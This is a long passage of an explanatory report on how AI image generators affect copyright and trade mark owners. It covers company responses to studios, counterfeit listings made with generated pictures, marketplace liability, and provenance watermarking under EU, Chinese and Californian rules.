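In all three disputes the company released the tool, the owners complained, and the company then restricted it:

| | Google | OpenAI | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool in dispute | Gemini and its image and video models | Sora 2 | Seedance 2.0 and Seedream 5.0 Lite |
| Before the complaints | Drew Disney characters | Owners had to opt out | Few effective safeguards, according to the studios |
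| Time to a visible change | About two months after Disney's letter | Three days to a promise of more control | Four days to a promise, six weeks to a safer release |
| Who clearly gained | Disney | Owners of well-known characters | The MPA's members |
| Agreement with owners | None announced | Disney licence, abandoned in March 2026 | Memorandum with the MPA, no licence announced |

OpenAI responded fastest but had also been the most open about putting the burden on copyright owners. Google took longest and apparently protected only the company that had written to it. ByteDance started with the least protection and ended with the broadest arrangement, since the MPA represents all the major studios. CapCut's promise to block copyrighted characters also covers, in principle, a character from a small Brazilian or Korean studio, but nobody outside ByteDance knows whether that character is on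 its list of blocked characters.

Under its licence, Disney would have allowed pictures of its characters in return for a stake in OpenAI and some control over how the characters appeared. Under the ByteDance memorandum, the MPA got a promise that such pictures would not appear. Fans have therefore ended up with fewer characters than the December announcement led them to expect.

### What a small artist gets

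An illustrator who has drawn a web comic about a fox for ten years might find pictures of her fox made by one of these generators. She could write to the company, as Disney did, but her letter would not make the news, and she would have no trade association to negotiate for her.

Google's two controls, Google-Extended and Content ID, would help an individual artist less than they would help Disney. She can use Google-Extended only if she can edit her website's settings, which many artists can't. YouTube reserves Content ID for copyright owners with a large body of work that other people often upload, so she probably wouldn't qualify.

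OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists is the only measure designed for people like her, and it does not help Disney. But it depends on the system recognising that a name belongs to a living artist, so it should work for a painter with an encyclopaedia entry but may well fail for an illustrator with 3,000 followers. It also doesn't cover her fox if a user describes the animal without mentioning her.

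Her one advantage over Disney is that a generator probably can't draw her fox from its name, since the fox may appear only a few times in the training data. The greater danger is that somebody uploads one of her drawings and asks for the same fox in a new scene. A name filter can't stop that, and no company can recognise an obscure fox unless its owner has supplied a picture to compare with the upload.

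The companies could let any artist submit reference pictures and then check uploads and outputs against them. Similarity scores like those researchers use to find copies would make this fairly easy. Deciding whom to believe would be harder, because people would also submit characters they don't own, or public-domain versions of characters such as Snow White. A company would need some proof of authorship and a way to settle disputes, as YouTube does for videos.

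### Should companies wait for a request?

The companies have a decent argument for adding filters only when owners ask. Copyright arises automatically, so there is no complete register of who owns which character. Some owners like fan pictures, as Altman said, and a company that blocked everything would stop them from choosing to allow them. American law already relies on owners to notify websites that store users' uploads, and since the Supreme Court's decision for Cox, a company is not contributorily liable just because it knows that some customers infringe.

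False alarms strengthen the argument for blocking only characters whose owners have objected, since a shorter list stops fewer harmless requests. Suppose the filter for each character wrongly stops one harmless request in 100,000, and these mistakes are independent. Filters for 1,000 characters would together stop about 1% of harmless requests. Filters for 100,000 characters would stop about 63%, and the generator would be close to useless.

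The rights holders answer that the law generally requires permission before copying, and that a company can't reverse this by announcing an opt-out. Under an opt-out, owners would have to find every new generator, learn its procedure and repeat the work for each new version. Much of the harm also happens early, because people have already shared the clips by the time Disney's lawyers can write a letter, even if that takes only a day or two. A later filter doesn't remove the copies already shared. The speed of the fixes also weakens the companies' defense, because if Google could install a filter in two months, it could presumably have done so before the letter.

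The rights holders are right that companies should block famous characters without waiting for a complaint. Google didn't need a letter to know that Elsa belongs to Disney, and by the calculation above, blocking 1,000 famous characters would also stop about 1% of harmless requests. A company could reduce that share by rewriting doubtful requests instead of refusing them. It could put those characters on the list before launch and remove any whose owners prefer to allow fan art. For the illustrator's fox, waiting for the owner's request is probably the only workable rule, because a company can't search for a character it has never heard of. But the company then has to act on her request as effectively as it did on Disney's, and none of the three companies has shown that it does.

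## Generated pictures in the sale of counterfeit goods

Unlike film studios, which object to generated pictures of their characters, a handbag company mostly objects to what people sell with the pictures. A seller can use a generated picture to advertise a physical counterfeit, take money for goods that don't exist, decorate merchandise, or make labels and papers that pass a fake off as genuine. Police and courts have already dealt with merchandise decorated with generated pictures, but the other three uses have mainly led to complaints, warnings and a few new marketplace rules.

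### Fake goods and goods that don't exist

Counterfeiters who sell online need pictures that look like the real product, and the obvious source is the brand's own photographs. The Fashion Law's *Temu Hit With Lawsuit Over Alleged Brandy Melville Counterfeits* describes a federal lawsuit in which the clothing label Brandy Melville accuses the marketplace Temu of selling counterfeits of its clothes, often with the label's own product photographs. An image generator lets a counterfeiter make a new picture instead. No reported court decision appears to deal with counterfeits advertised with generated pictures, perhaps because a buyer who receives a bad copy has little reason to ask how the seller made the picture.

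Making a picture of counterfeit goods is also easier than making the goods. GamesRadar+'s *Final Fantasy 7 Tifa Lockhart counterfeit figure scheme leads to 13 arrests* concerns fake figures of a video game character. A generator could produce advertisements for such figures, but somebody still has to mould, paint and ship them.

In *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise* (2026), Sataua recounts that buyers on Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods, complained in 2024 that toys they had crocheted from purchased patterns looked nothing like the pictures, which they suspected were AI-generated. Another buyer paid $4.38 for plans to build a picnic table and received instructions for a different one, which a trade group gave away free. The listing used a furniture company's photograph without permission. The stolen photograph was enough to mislead the buyer, and it isn't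 clear whether AI played any part in the sale.

### Posters and puzzles

Two men in Japan used AI to make posters of anime characters, including Asuka from *Evangelion* and Dark Magician Girl from *Yu-Gi-Oh!*, and police found the posters on an online auction site, according to SoraNews24's *Sexy AI-generated Evangelion, Yu-Gi-Oh art sales lead to copyright infringement charges* (2025). One earned about 10 million yen ($63,700) between May 2023 and March 2024. The other earned 5.7 million yen. Both admitted violating copyright.

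Bootleg posters of Asuka predate image generators. In 2021, police in the same prefecture charged a Tokyo woman who had sold one and had 52 other bootleg posters at home. She had bought them in bulk online, according to SoraNews24's *Tokyo woman in trouble with the law* (2021). A seller with an image generator doesn't need that kind of supplier. The generator may also have widened the range of characters on sale, since the men's stock apparently included the heroine of a short-lived 1999 series that few people remember.

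Four people in Beijing received sentences of up to 18 months in prison, with fines, for selling more than 3,000 jigsaw puzzles. They made the puzzles from illustrations they had found online and altered with AI software, according to Cao (2025), in *Beijing court hands AI copyright violators up to 18 months in prison*. Their profits exceeded 270,000 yuan ($37,556). Sookman (2025), in *AI Visual Effects and Copyright Infringement*, describes the method as picture-to-picture generation with only minor modifications. The prosecutors could therefore compare each puzzle with the original illustration without having to search a training set.

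That case began when an illustrator found her work for sale and went to the police, who eventually identified six affected artists. An artist whose characters are too obscure for any filter to cover may find it easier to pursue a seller with a stock of puzzles than the company that made the generator.

Both cases were about copyright, so the posters and puzzles were, strictly speaking, pirated goods, not counterfeits, unless they also copied a registered trade mark.

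### Labels, certificates and receipts

Counterfeiters have long used false paperwork. An insurance broker told the Financial Times that chatbots now help fraudsters in the art market forge invoices, valuations and certificates of authenticity, according to Futurism's *For Art's Sake*. ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* reports that some owners are honestly mistaken, because they asked a chatbot about a painting and believed the references it invented. A valuer quoted there says AI makes an old practice "a little easier and a little faster", which seems plausible, since these documents are mostly text.

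Image generators matter more when companies accept a photograph of a document as proof. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists passports, cheques, receipts and damaged property among the things that companies now accept as images. Marketplaces may also ask a seller for a picture of an invoice to show where her stock came from. A convincing fake invoice could get a counterfeit item through a check that would have rejected it on the listing photograph alone.

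In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly traffic in labels, packaging or documentation with a counterfeit mark, even for people who never handle the goods. The law applies regardless of how the label was designed. No reported prosecution appears to involve a label or box made with an image generator, but such a case is more likely now that newer models produce better lettering.

### How much of the trade involves AI?

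The standard estimate of international trade in counterfeit and pirated goods comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and EUIPO, the European Union's intellectual property office. They put it at about $467 billion in 2021 (OECD, *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion*, 2025). That was up to 2.3% of world trade, and fakes made up as much as 4.7% of the EU's imports (OECD/EUIPO, *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025*, 2025).

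Neither figure measures AI's share of the trade. The data are from 2021, the year before Stable Diffusion came out, so the estimate can't show how image generators have affected the trade. It also covers only trade between countries, which leaves out domestic sales such as a poster printed in Yokohama and sold in Osaka. Still, the figures show how large the trade was without generators. The OECD's *Global Trade in Fakes* gives earlier estimates of $461 billion for 2013, $509 billion for 2016 and $464 billion for 2019.

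Most estimates of the share of fake listings that use AI images come from companies that sell brand protection, which have an interest in a large number. The estimates may still be right, since these companies look at more listings than anyone except the marketplaces. But a company that publishes one should explain how it identified the generated images, because a good one may look no different from a studio photograph.

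The law firm Keltie takes the opposite view, that talk about AI distracts from "the overwhelming volume of relatively unsophisticated infringements". A brand reports 50 listings, and by the time the marketplace has removed them, another 50 have appeared. Keltie also points out that domain name disputes at the World Intellectual Property Organization rose from 2,755 to 6,282 a year over a decade. Keltie sells enforcement too, so a problem of volume suits its business, but it has less reason than a software company to play down AI.

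Keltie is probably right about what most brands face today. The domain name figures are weak evidence either way, because they don't separate AI's effect from the growth of online shopping. But AI and the volume of listings are partly linked. Keltie accepts that a generator can produce a copycat website, its product descriptions and its advertising within minutes. Some of the crude listings may therefore exist only because AI made them quick to produce.

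### A seller's photograph of a handbag

A seller asks a generator for a photograph of a luxury brand's best-known bag on a café table. The picture shows the brand's logo, and she posts it on a marketplace under the brand's name for $300. Her position in American law depends mostly on what she sends the buyer:

| What the buyer receives | Trade mark law | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| A fake bag with the logo | Counterfeiting | Deceptive |
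| A similar bag without the logo | Probably infringement, because the listing used the name and logo | Deceptive |
| Nothing | Possibly infringement, because she used the name to offer goods | Fraud |
| The genuine bag, second-hand | Usually lawful | Deceptive if the picture hides wear |

A brand can claim between $1,000 and $200,000 from a seller of counterfeits for each counterfeited mark and type of goods, without proving what it lost. The maximum rises to $2 million if the seller acted wilfully.

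Anyone may resell a genuine handbag and use the brand's name to identify it. But the generated picture shows a bag without scratches, and the one the buyer is paying for has them. The brand may have no claim over this, but the buyer does. Under consumer law, the question is generally whether the listing misled the buyer in a way that mattered, and it is no excuse that software made the picture. The Consumer Federation of America's *From AI Chatbots to Fake Sellers* likewise argues that businesses should not escape responsibility because AI produced the information.

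Rules made specifically for generated pictures can fail to cover the counterfeit product itself. *Amazon посилює боротьбу з використанням продавцями ШІ зображень* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon told sellers to label listing pictures that contain photorealistic AI-generated people, after New York passed a law on "synthetic performers" in advertising. A seller of counterfeit bags would have to label a picture of a generated woman carrying the bag, but this rule would not require a label on a generated picture of the bag alone.

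### Why a copyright takedown can fail

Copyright doesn't appear in the table because it doesn't depend on what the buyer receives. It depends on where the picture came from.

If the seller had copied the photograph from the brand's website, the brand's lawyers could send the marketplace a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The notice would identify the original photograph and the listing, so an employee could compare them. The marketplace would have a strong reason to remove the copy because it could otherwise lose its protection from damages.

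A counterfeit seller's generated photograph of a handbag can differ from the brand's own photographs in angle and light, and can be set in a café that doesn't exist. The brand's copyright in its photographs doesn't extend to every picture of the bag, and American copyright law doesn't protect a handbag's useful shape. The brand would therefore have no copied work to identify in a copyright takedown notice, and a lawyer who knowingly misrepresents that the picture infringes can be liable for damages.

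There are exceptions. A print or drawing on the bag may have its own copyright, and the generated picture may reproduce it. The generator may have memorised a catalogue photograph, as Stable Diffusion did with some products. Or the seller may have uploaded the brand's photograph and asked only for a new background, in which case the image of the bag is still a copy, much like the illustrations on the Beijing puzzles.

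The brand can still bring a trade mark claim, because that claim doesn't depend on copying a picture. The seller has used the brand's name and logo to sell a bag, whether the image came from a camera or a generator. However, the 1998 act doesn't cover trade marks, so the brand has to use the marketplace's own complaints procedure or go to court. The complaint is also harder to check than a copyright complaint, which a marketplace can settle by seeing that two photographs are identical. A trade mark complaint about a handbag usually depends on whether the goods are genuine. A generated image contains no evidence of that, whereas a real photograph of a fake might have shown flaws such as crooked stitching.

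### When the marketplace is liable

A 1982 Supreme Court case about generic drugs set the main American test for contributory trade mark infringement. A supplier is liable if it intentionally induces infringement or keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. *AI-Powered Trademark Enforcement and Online Intermediary Liability* (Colangelo, 2026) explains how a federal appeals court applied this test to eBay. Tiffany, the jeweller, showed that eBay knew in general that people sold fake Tiffany goods on the site, but the court held that eBay had to know about particular listings or sellers to be liable. The court added that a marketplace may not deliberately avoid finding out, and it gave eBay credit for using software and manual searches to look for fakes.

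So the marketplace is fairly safe until somebody reports the handbag or its own systems flag it. After that, leaving the listing up becomes risky.

Under European law, a marketplace's liability depends more on what the marketplace itself does. In L'Oréal v eBay, the EU Court of Justice held that a marketplace that helps infringers by optimising or promoting their offers plays an active role and can lose its protection from liability. Amazon now provides AI tools that sellers use to create listing content. If a marketplace's own tool generated the picture of a counterfeit handbag, the marketplace might struggle to argue that its role was passive, although it could answer that the tool runs automatically and works the same way for every seller. In a 2022 ruling about Louboutin shoes, the same court said that Amazon could be directly liable if a reasonably observant shopper would think Amazon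 itself was selling the goods. Relevant facts include whether Amazon presents all listings in a uniform design, shows its logo beside them, and stores and ships the shoes.

Crowell's *Counterfeiting Litigation Targets Online Marketplaces* (2026) reports that American brands are also shifting their lawsuits from individual sellers to the platforms. They argue that a marketplace effectively makes the sale when it controls who sells and how. Some marketplaces have responded by joining brands as plaintiffs against counterfeiters, which helps them recover refunds they have paid and makes them less likely to be sued themselves.

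Marketplaces also have duties to shoppers. In the US, the INFORM Consumers Act requires them to collect and verify information about sellers who pass 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. Our handbag seller would fall below this threshold if she sold only a few bags. In a complaint published by the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, the US government accuses Temu of violating the act and the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires marketplaces to check the identity of all traders who sell to consumers, regardless of how much they sell.

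### The generator's maker and its usage policy

The company that made the generator is less directly involved in the sale. It does not offer the handbag for sale, and most people who ask for a picture of one are not selling counterfeits. Under the 1982 test, the company would risk liability if it advertised the generator to counterfeiters, or kept serving the seller after the brand had identified her account and shown what she was doing. The Supreme Court's decision in favour of Cox concerned copyright and did not replace that test, but AI companies will presumably argue that courts should narrow trade mark liability in the same way.

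The High Court in London held Stability AI responsible for Getty watermarks in pictures its model made for users who had not asked for a watermark. The handbag seller is easier to blame because she asked for the brand by name.

Usage policies cover counterfeiting in general terms. Midjourney's terms forbid users to infringe anyone's rights, and OpenAI's contain a similar ban. Google's policy on generative AI prohibits intellectual property violations and, separately, fraud and deception. Someone who uses a generated photograph to sell a fake bag breaks these rules, whether or not the rules mention counterfeits. The European code of practice adds no further restriction because it doesn't cover trade marks.

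There seems to be no published test of how well companies enforce these rules against counterfeiters. The closest evidence is the Sony AI study of 14 models, in which even the three strictest models almost never refused a request for a logo. They might still refuse a user who said she was making counterfeit goods, but few counterfeiters would say so.

### What a filter can't know

Refusing every request for a branded product would stop the handbag seller, but it would also block people with legitimate uses. The brand's marketing department may want a picture of the same bag on the same café table, a second-hand dealer may want a banner for her shop of genuine bags, and a journalist may need an illustration for an article about fakes. All of them could type the same prompt and receive the same picture, and the filter has only the prompt and the picture to check.

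Parody is also hard for filters to handle. In 2016 American courts sided with My Other Bag, a company that sold canvas totes printed with cartoon drawings of Louis Vuitton handbags. An output filter that looked for Louis Vuitton's pattern would have blocked those drawings. In a 2023 case about a dog toy shaped like a whisky bottle, the Supreme Court made it harder for parodists to defend themselves when they use the joke as their own brand. A filter can't apply that distinction either, because it depends on what the artist later does with the drawing.

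The generator's maker can do a little better by considering who is asking and what they ask for. It could let a brand's verified staff generate pictures of its products freely, as it might for a film studio's licensees. It could also treat requests for another company's certificate of authenticity as more suspicious than requests for a picture of its handbag, since far fewer people have an innocent use for the certificate. But when the picture is generated, the maker can't know the decisive fact, which is whether the seller has a genuine bag.

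### How marketplaces look past the picture

A marketplace knows much more about the seller. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) describes checks on identity documents, bank statements and addresses, continued monitoring after registration, and software that links accounts to sellers it has already banned. Its models also analyze a listing's words, pictures and price together, so they may still detect a listing with an obscured logo if the price is suspicious. According to Amazon's *Building trust at global scale*, the company also tests new detectors on generated pictures of logo misuse that hasn't happened yet.

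Combining weak signals can produce strong evidence. If the signals are independent, the odds that a listing is fake are

$$\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{signals})}{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{signals})}=\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{genuine})}\times r_1\times r_2\times r_3$$

where each $r$ is how many times more common a signal is among fakes than among genuine listings. Suppose 1% of handbag listings are fake. A very low price is 10 times as common among the fakes, a missing supplier invoice 5 times and a new account 3 times. A listing with all three has odds of 150 to 99, or about a 60% chance of being fake. Now suppose the marketplace knows only that the photograph came from a generator, and that this is 1.5 times as common among fakes because plenty of honest sellers use generators too. The chance rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Real signals overlap, so the true figures would be less dramatic,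 but as honest sellers take up these tools, a generated picture becomes a poorer sign of a fake.

Amazon says its controls blocked more than 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them. This figure leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. If Amazon blocked 9,990,000 listings and brands reported another 10,000, the figure would be 99.9%, even if a further 500,000 listings for fakes went unnoticed. Some of the blocked listings may also have been genuine, since they were only "suspected".

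Checking the goods rather than their pictures avoids much of this problem. In Amazon's Transparency programme, brands put a unique code on each unit, and Amazon says it has verified more than 2.7 billion units this way. A seller whose bag has no valid code can't pass this check with a convincing picture. But the programme protects only brands that enrol, and a genuine handbag made before its brand joined won't have a code.

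Since 22 October 2026, Etsy sellers have had to show the product itself, in a real setting, in one or more unaltered photographs per listing. Etsy has also banned listings that bots generate without human involvement. The rules cover nearly 6 million sellers, according to *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing* (Rijo, 2026). They should help buyers of crochet patterns, because sellers now have to show a real toy made from the instructions. They do less about counterfeits, because a counterfeiter who has a fake bag can photograph it.

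Etsy also makes exceptions for digital products, customised items and print-on-demand goods, as Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026) notes. The last exception is practical because a print-on-demand shirt doesn't exist until somebody orders it, but generated characters are most likely to end up on shirts and posters. Etsy still has to distinguish unaltered photographs from altered or generated ones. Andrei Hagiu, a business professor at Boston University, told Sataua that working out how somebody made a product or an image is costly and that enforcement "will inevitably be imperfect". A reliable provenance mark would make it easier to check the photograph, but not whether the product in it is genuine.

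Colangelo expects marketplaces to do more of this policing in advance, even though neither American nor European law imposes a general duty to monitor. He thinks automated enforcement threatens free expression less in trade mark cases than in copyright cases. This is plausible for handbags, since few listings express an opinion. Second-hand dealers are most at risk from the software's mistakes, because they sell genuine bags at low prices, without an invoice from the brand and perhaps with a generated photograph, much as a counterfeiter would.

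## Marks that record where an image came from

A marketplace that suspects a seller of using AI to generate a handbag photograph can look for a provenance mark, which is either signed data attached to the file or a signal hidden in the pixels. According to AI Productivity, OpenAI announced wider use of both kinds on 19 May 2026, and a public tool for checking images. European law now requires most image generators to mark their images.

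### A handbag picture with Content Credentials

The main standard for signed data is Content Credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, OpenAI, Sony and Nikon.

Suppose the seller's generator supports the standard. When it finishes the picture of a bag on a café table, its software writes a few statements about how it made the picture. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses the word "assertions" for these statements. The software lists them in a "claim", signs the claim, and packs everything into a "manifest" inside the picture file. A much simplified manifest might look like this:

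```
Assertion 1:  a generative AI model created this picture
Assertion 2:  hash of the picture = 2f90c4...
Claim:        Example Generator 3.1, 5 December 2026
              hash of assertion 1 = 7c1e08...
              hash of assertion 2 = b35d6a...
Signature:    Example AI Company
```

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. The software skips the part of the file reserved for the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash.

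When the marketplace receives the file, its software calculates the hashes again and compares them with those in the manifest. It then checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers. If the seller has recoloured the logo in a program that doesn't support the standard, the hashes no longer match. C2PA points out that even an accidental change breaks the link between the file and the manifest. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new manifest that records the change and refers to the old one.

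The check is only as reliable as the list of trusted issuers. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one. According to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), C2PA also runs a programme that assesses generators, checking tools and certificate issuers against published security requirements before listing them.

According to C2PA, a valid credential shows only that the data is intact and comes from a trusted signer, so its assertions can still be false. CAWG, a group that writes additions to the standard, explains in *Identity Assertion* (2024) that the signer is the company that supplied the software, not the person who used it. CAWG has designed a separate assertion that can name a person, but a counterfeiter is unlikely to fill it in.

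### When a website strips the data

The handbag seller can remove the manifest without defeating its signature. The manifest is extra data in the file, and it disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a website saves its own smaller copy of an upload. The marketplace's software then has no manifest to check, so it can't distinguish the picture from one taken on an old phone that never supported the standard.

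The Washington Post tested whether social platforms preserve these marks, using a video from Sora, OpenAI's now discontinued video generator. Its reporters confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the data or let users see it, and only YouTube displayed any indication that the video was AI-generated.

A company can keep a second copy of the manifest in a database and look it up from the picture's content. ImgKey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* contrasts the exact hash with a "soft binding", a fingerprint or watermark that survives moderate changes. The copy helps only if the checker knows which database to search.

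### A signal in the pixels

Google's SynthID puts the mark in the picture itself, so the mark can survive when a website discards the attached data. An encoder makes faint changes to the finished picture, and a decoder later checks for them. The encoder can therefore be used with any image generator, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on the system. Massin notes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that Google's partners now include OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA.

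A signature is either valid or invalid, but a watermark detector usually returns a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score is enough. A toy scheme, far simpler than Google's, shows what is at stake. The encoder hides a fixed code of 20 ones and zeros. An ordinary photograph matches each digit by chance half the time, while a marked picture that a website has compressed still matches each digit 90% of the time. If the detector requires at least $k$ matches, the chance that it wrongly flags an ordinary photograph is

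$$P(\text{false alarm})=\sum_{i=k}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\frac{1}{2^{20}}$$

| Matches required | False alarms per million photographs | Marked pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 88% |
| 18 | 201 | 32% |
| 16 | 5,909 | 4% |

A longer code makes both errors less likely. With 100 digits and a limit of 75, the probability of each falls below five in a million. But the encoder has to fit five times as many digits into the same picture, so it must either change the picture more noticeably or make each digit fainter and easier to lose.

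The operator can also set two limits and have the detector give no answer for scores between them. *SynthID-Image* treats what counts as a positive and when to abstain as deployment decisions. The right choice depends on how the result will be used. A marketplace that removes listings automatically needs a strict limit because a false alarm loses an honest seller a sale, while a studio's investigator who only wants leads can accept a looser one.

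### How well marks survive

Watermarks have to withstand common changes to images. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission commissioned, lists compression, screenshots, cropping, mirroring, rotation, and printing followed by scanning. The last matters most for posters and T-shirts. But the code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may test against their own, so their figures may not be comparable.

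In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a test of whether platforms tell users that content is AI-generated. The five platforms tested labelled 169 of 516 posts containing AI images and videos, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for AI images, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material made with their own generators.

A second audit in 2026 used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports these results:

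| Platform | Share labelled in 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. The outcome depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload the file. Some failures began with the generator. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its own meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

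These audits checked for visible labels, so they don't show whether platforms read the marks embedded in images. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A marketplace could likewise use marks to screen listings without showing shoppers anything. Neither audit covered marketplaces such as Amazon or Etsy, so there is little evidence of whether they do this.

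### Europe's marking and labelling duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that provides an image generator to mark every generated picture in a form that software can read, and to make a way of detecting the mark available. A business that uses the generator must add a visible label if the picture is a deep fake.

The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new generators. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a late amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026, an extension that has just run out. Pictures made before 2 August need no mark. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

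"Deep fake" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech because it includes objects. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a generated picture that makes a product look better than it is. A picture can count as a deep fake even if the bag in it doesn't exist, as long as the bag plausibly could. Our handbag seller would have to label her picture if she uses it to sell to Europeans and sells regularly enough to count as a professional. She probably wouldn't have to label a picture of a real bag on a generated café table, provided that the picture didn't mislead buyers about the bag.

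The visible label will help film studios less. A cartoon character who is obviously a drawing is unlikely to pass for something real, so a picture of him usually won't be a deep fake, however closely it copies the studio's design. The generator still has to add its hidden mark.

Article 50 doesn't cover websites that only host other people's pictures. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but a platform that strips Content Credentials from an upload doesn't break the rule. This is a serious gap, because the Washington Post's test suggests that many marks are lost when images are uploaded.

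The voluntary code by Bontcheva and colleagues offers companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. It is separate from the European code with the copyright chapter. Signatories promise to mark pictures with both signed data and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the Act's requirements. They also promise to provide a detector that is generally free to use, and to forbid users, in their terms, from deliberately removing the signed data. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed data.

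OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Black Forest Labs and Getty Images have signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Midjourney, Stability AI and ByteDance were not on the list in September. They must still obey the Act, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

IPTC notes that anyone looking for a watermark currently has to try each company's detector. That is slow, and the errors add up. If a marketplace ran every picture through 50 detectors, and each detector wrongly flagged one photograph in 10,000, together they would wrongly flag about one in 200. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by adding a public marker to each picture that software can use to find the right detector.

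### China and California

Since September 2025, China has required platforms to review and label AI content, as Indicator notes. Generators must put identifying data in the file and add a visible label to pictures that could confuse the public. Platforms must check for the identifying data. They label a picture as generated if they find the data, as possibly generated if only the user says it is AI-generated, and as suspected if their own software detects traces of AI. A picture that has lost its data can therefore still receive a label, although the "suspected" label depends on guesswork.

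California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. From 2 August 2026, under amendments passed in 2025, their operators must put a hidden disclosure in each picture and offer a free detector. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. That would address the failure the Washington Post found. However, the law's definition of a large platform covers social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search, so it probably leaves out marketplaces such as Etsy.

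### What a mark proves for a rights holder

Marking or labelling an infringing picture does not make it lawful. Under the Commission's guidelines, when somebody reports a labelled picture, the platform must judge it under laws such as copyright and trade mark law as if the label were not there.

| Question | What a valid mark shows |
|---|---|
| Did a generator make or alter the picture? | Yes |
| Which service did it? | Usually |
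| Who typed the prompt? | Normally nothing |
| Does the picture copy a protected work? | Nothing |
| Did its maker have a licence? | Nothing |

If a toy company with a licence for a cartoon character and a counterfeiter without one both use the same generator, their pictures would have the same kind of mark. To tell them apart, the studio that owns the character needs its own records of whom it has licensed.

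A missing mark is even weaker evidence of where an image came from. If a marketplace had 1,000 handbag pictures, half of them generated, and a third of the generated ones still had a readable mark, a detector would find about 167 pictures. Of the 833 left, 333 would be generated, so the marketplace would be wrong about 40% of them if it treated every unmarked picture as a photograph.

Marks could be more useful in court. Under the Chinese guidance of September 2026, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant's AI generated the disputed picture. A studio that finds its character on a market stall may have no way to prove this without a mark. The European code could help, because signatories must let users download a signed detection result that includes a hash of the picture, the identity of the detector and the time. A judge can then confirm months later that the result belongs to the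 file in evidence. The result should still come with the detector's error rate, because a watermark match is probabilistic.

A mark identifying the generator would add little to the Hollywood lawsuits against Midjourney, where nobody doubts which generator made the pictures. It is more useful when a picture comes from a stranger.

An artist might also use a time-stamped manifest, which C2PA describes as proof that a file existed at a given time. If her drawing of a fox has a time stamp from 2024, a seller can't plausibly say she copied it from a picture he generated in 2026. But the time stamp doesn't prove that she drew it.

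Finding the person who made a picture is harder. The mark may lead the studio to the service, which might know the customer. But the Commission says marking should not involve information about the picture's creator, and the European code creates no general duty to keep prompts. The service could have deleted its records by the time a court order arrives.

A mark could show that the picture in a counterfeit listing was AI-generated and not the unaltered photograph Etsy requires. It would be fairer to honest sellers if it also recorded what the AI had done. The code encourages companies to record the type of edit, such as removing an object, and allows detectors to show which part of a picture changed. A marketplace could then accept a picture with a new background but question one where the product itself had been changed, such as by adding a new clasp.

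### Open models, lost marks and false ones

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can mark every picture before the user receives it. It loses that control once people download the model and run it themselves. If a separate program adds the watermark, they can leave that program out. Developers can make the watermark harder to avoid by building it into the model's weights, which the European code encourages but doesn't require.

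The law is also looser for open-source models. Article 50 covers complete open-source systems, but the Commission's guidelines exempt a model released on its own as a component for others to build on. For open-source releases, the code calls only for a warning in the documentation against removing signed data. These rules don't affect copies of older models that people have already downloaded, such as early versions of Stable Diffusion, which will keep working without any new marks.

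Heavy editing or passing the picture through another generator can also weaken a watermark, so Bontcheva and colleagues ask companies to test their marks against deliberate removal as well as everyday edits. Counterfeiters have a reason to choose a tool that adds no mark, or to remove the mark, and honest sellers don't. Marks will therefore tend to identify pictures from honest and careless sellers more often than those from professional counterfeiters.

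The code also requires tests against copied marks. Someone who added a generator's watermark to a real photograph could make the photographer look like a fraud, or help a pirate argue that the picture was never the photographer's own work. Signed data is harder to misuse this way because its hash matches only one file. A watermark without matching signed data is therefore weaker evidence than the two together, although an innocent upload to a social platform often leaves an image with only the watermark.

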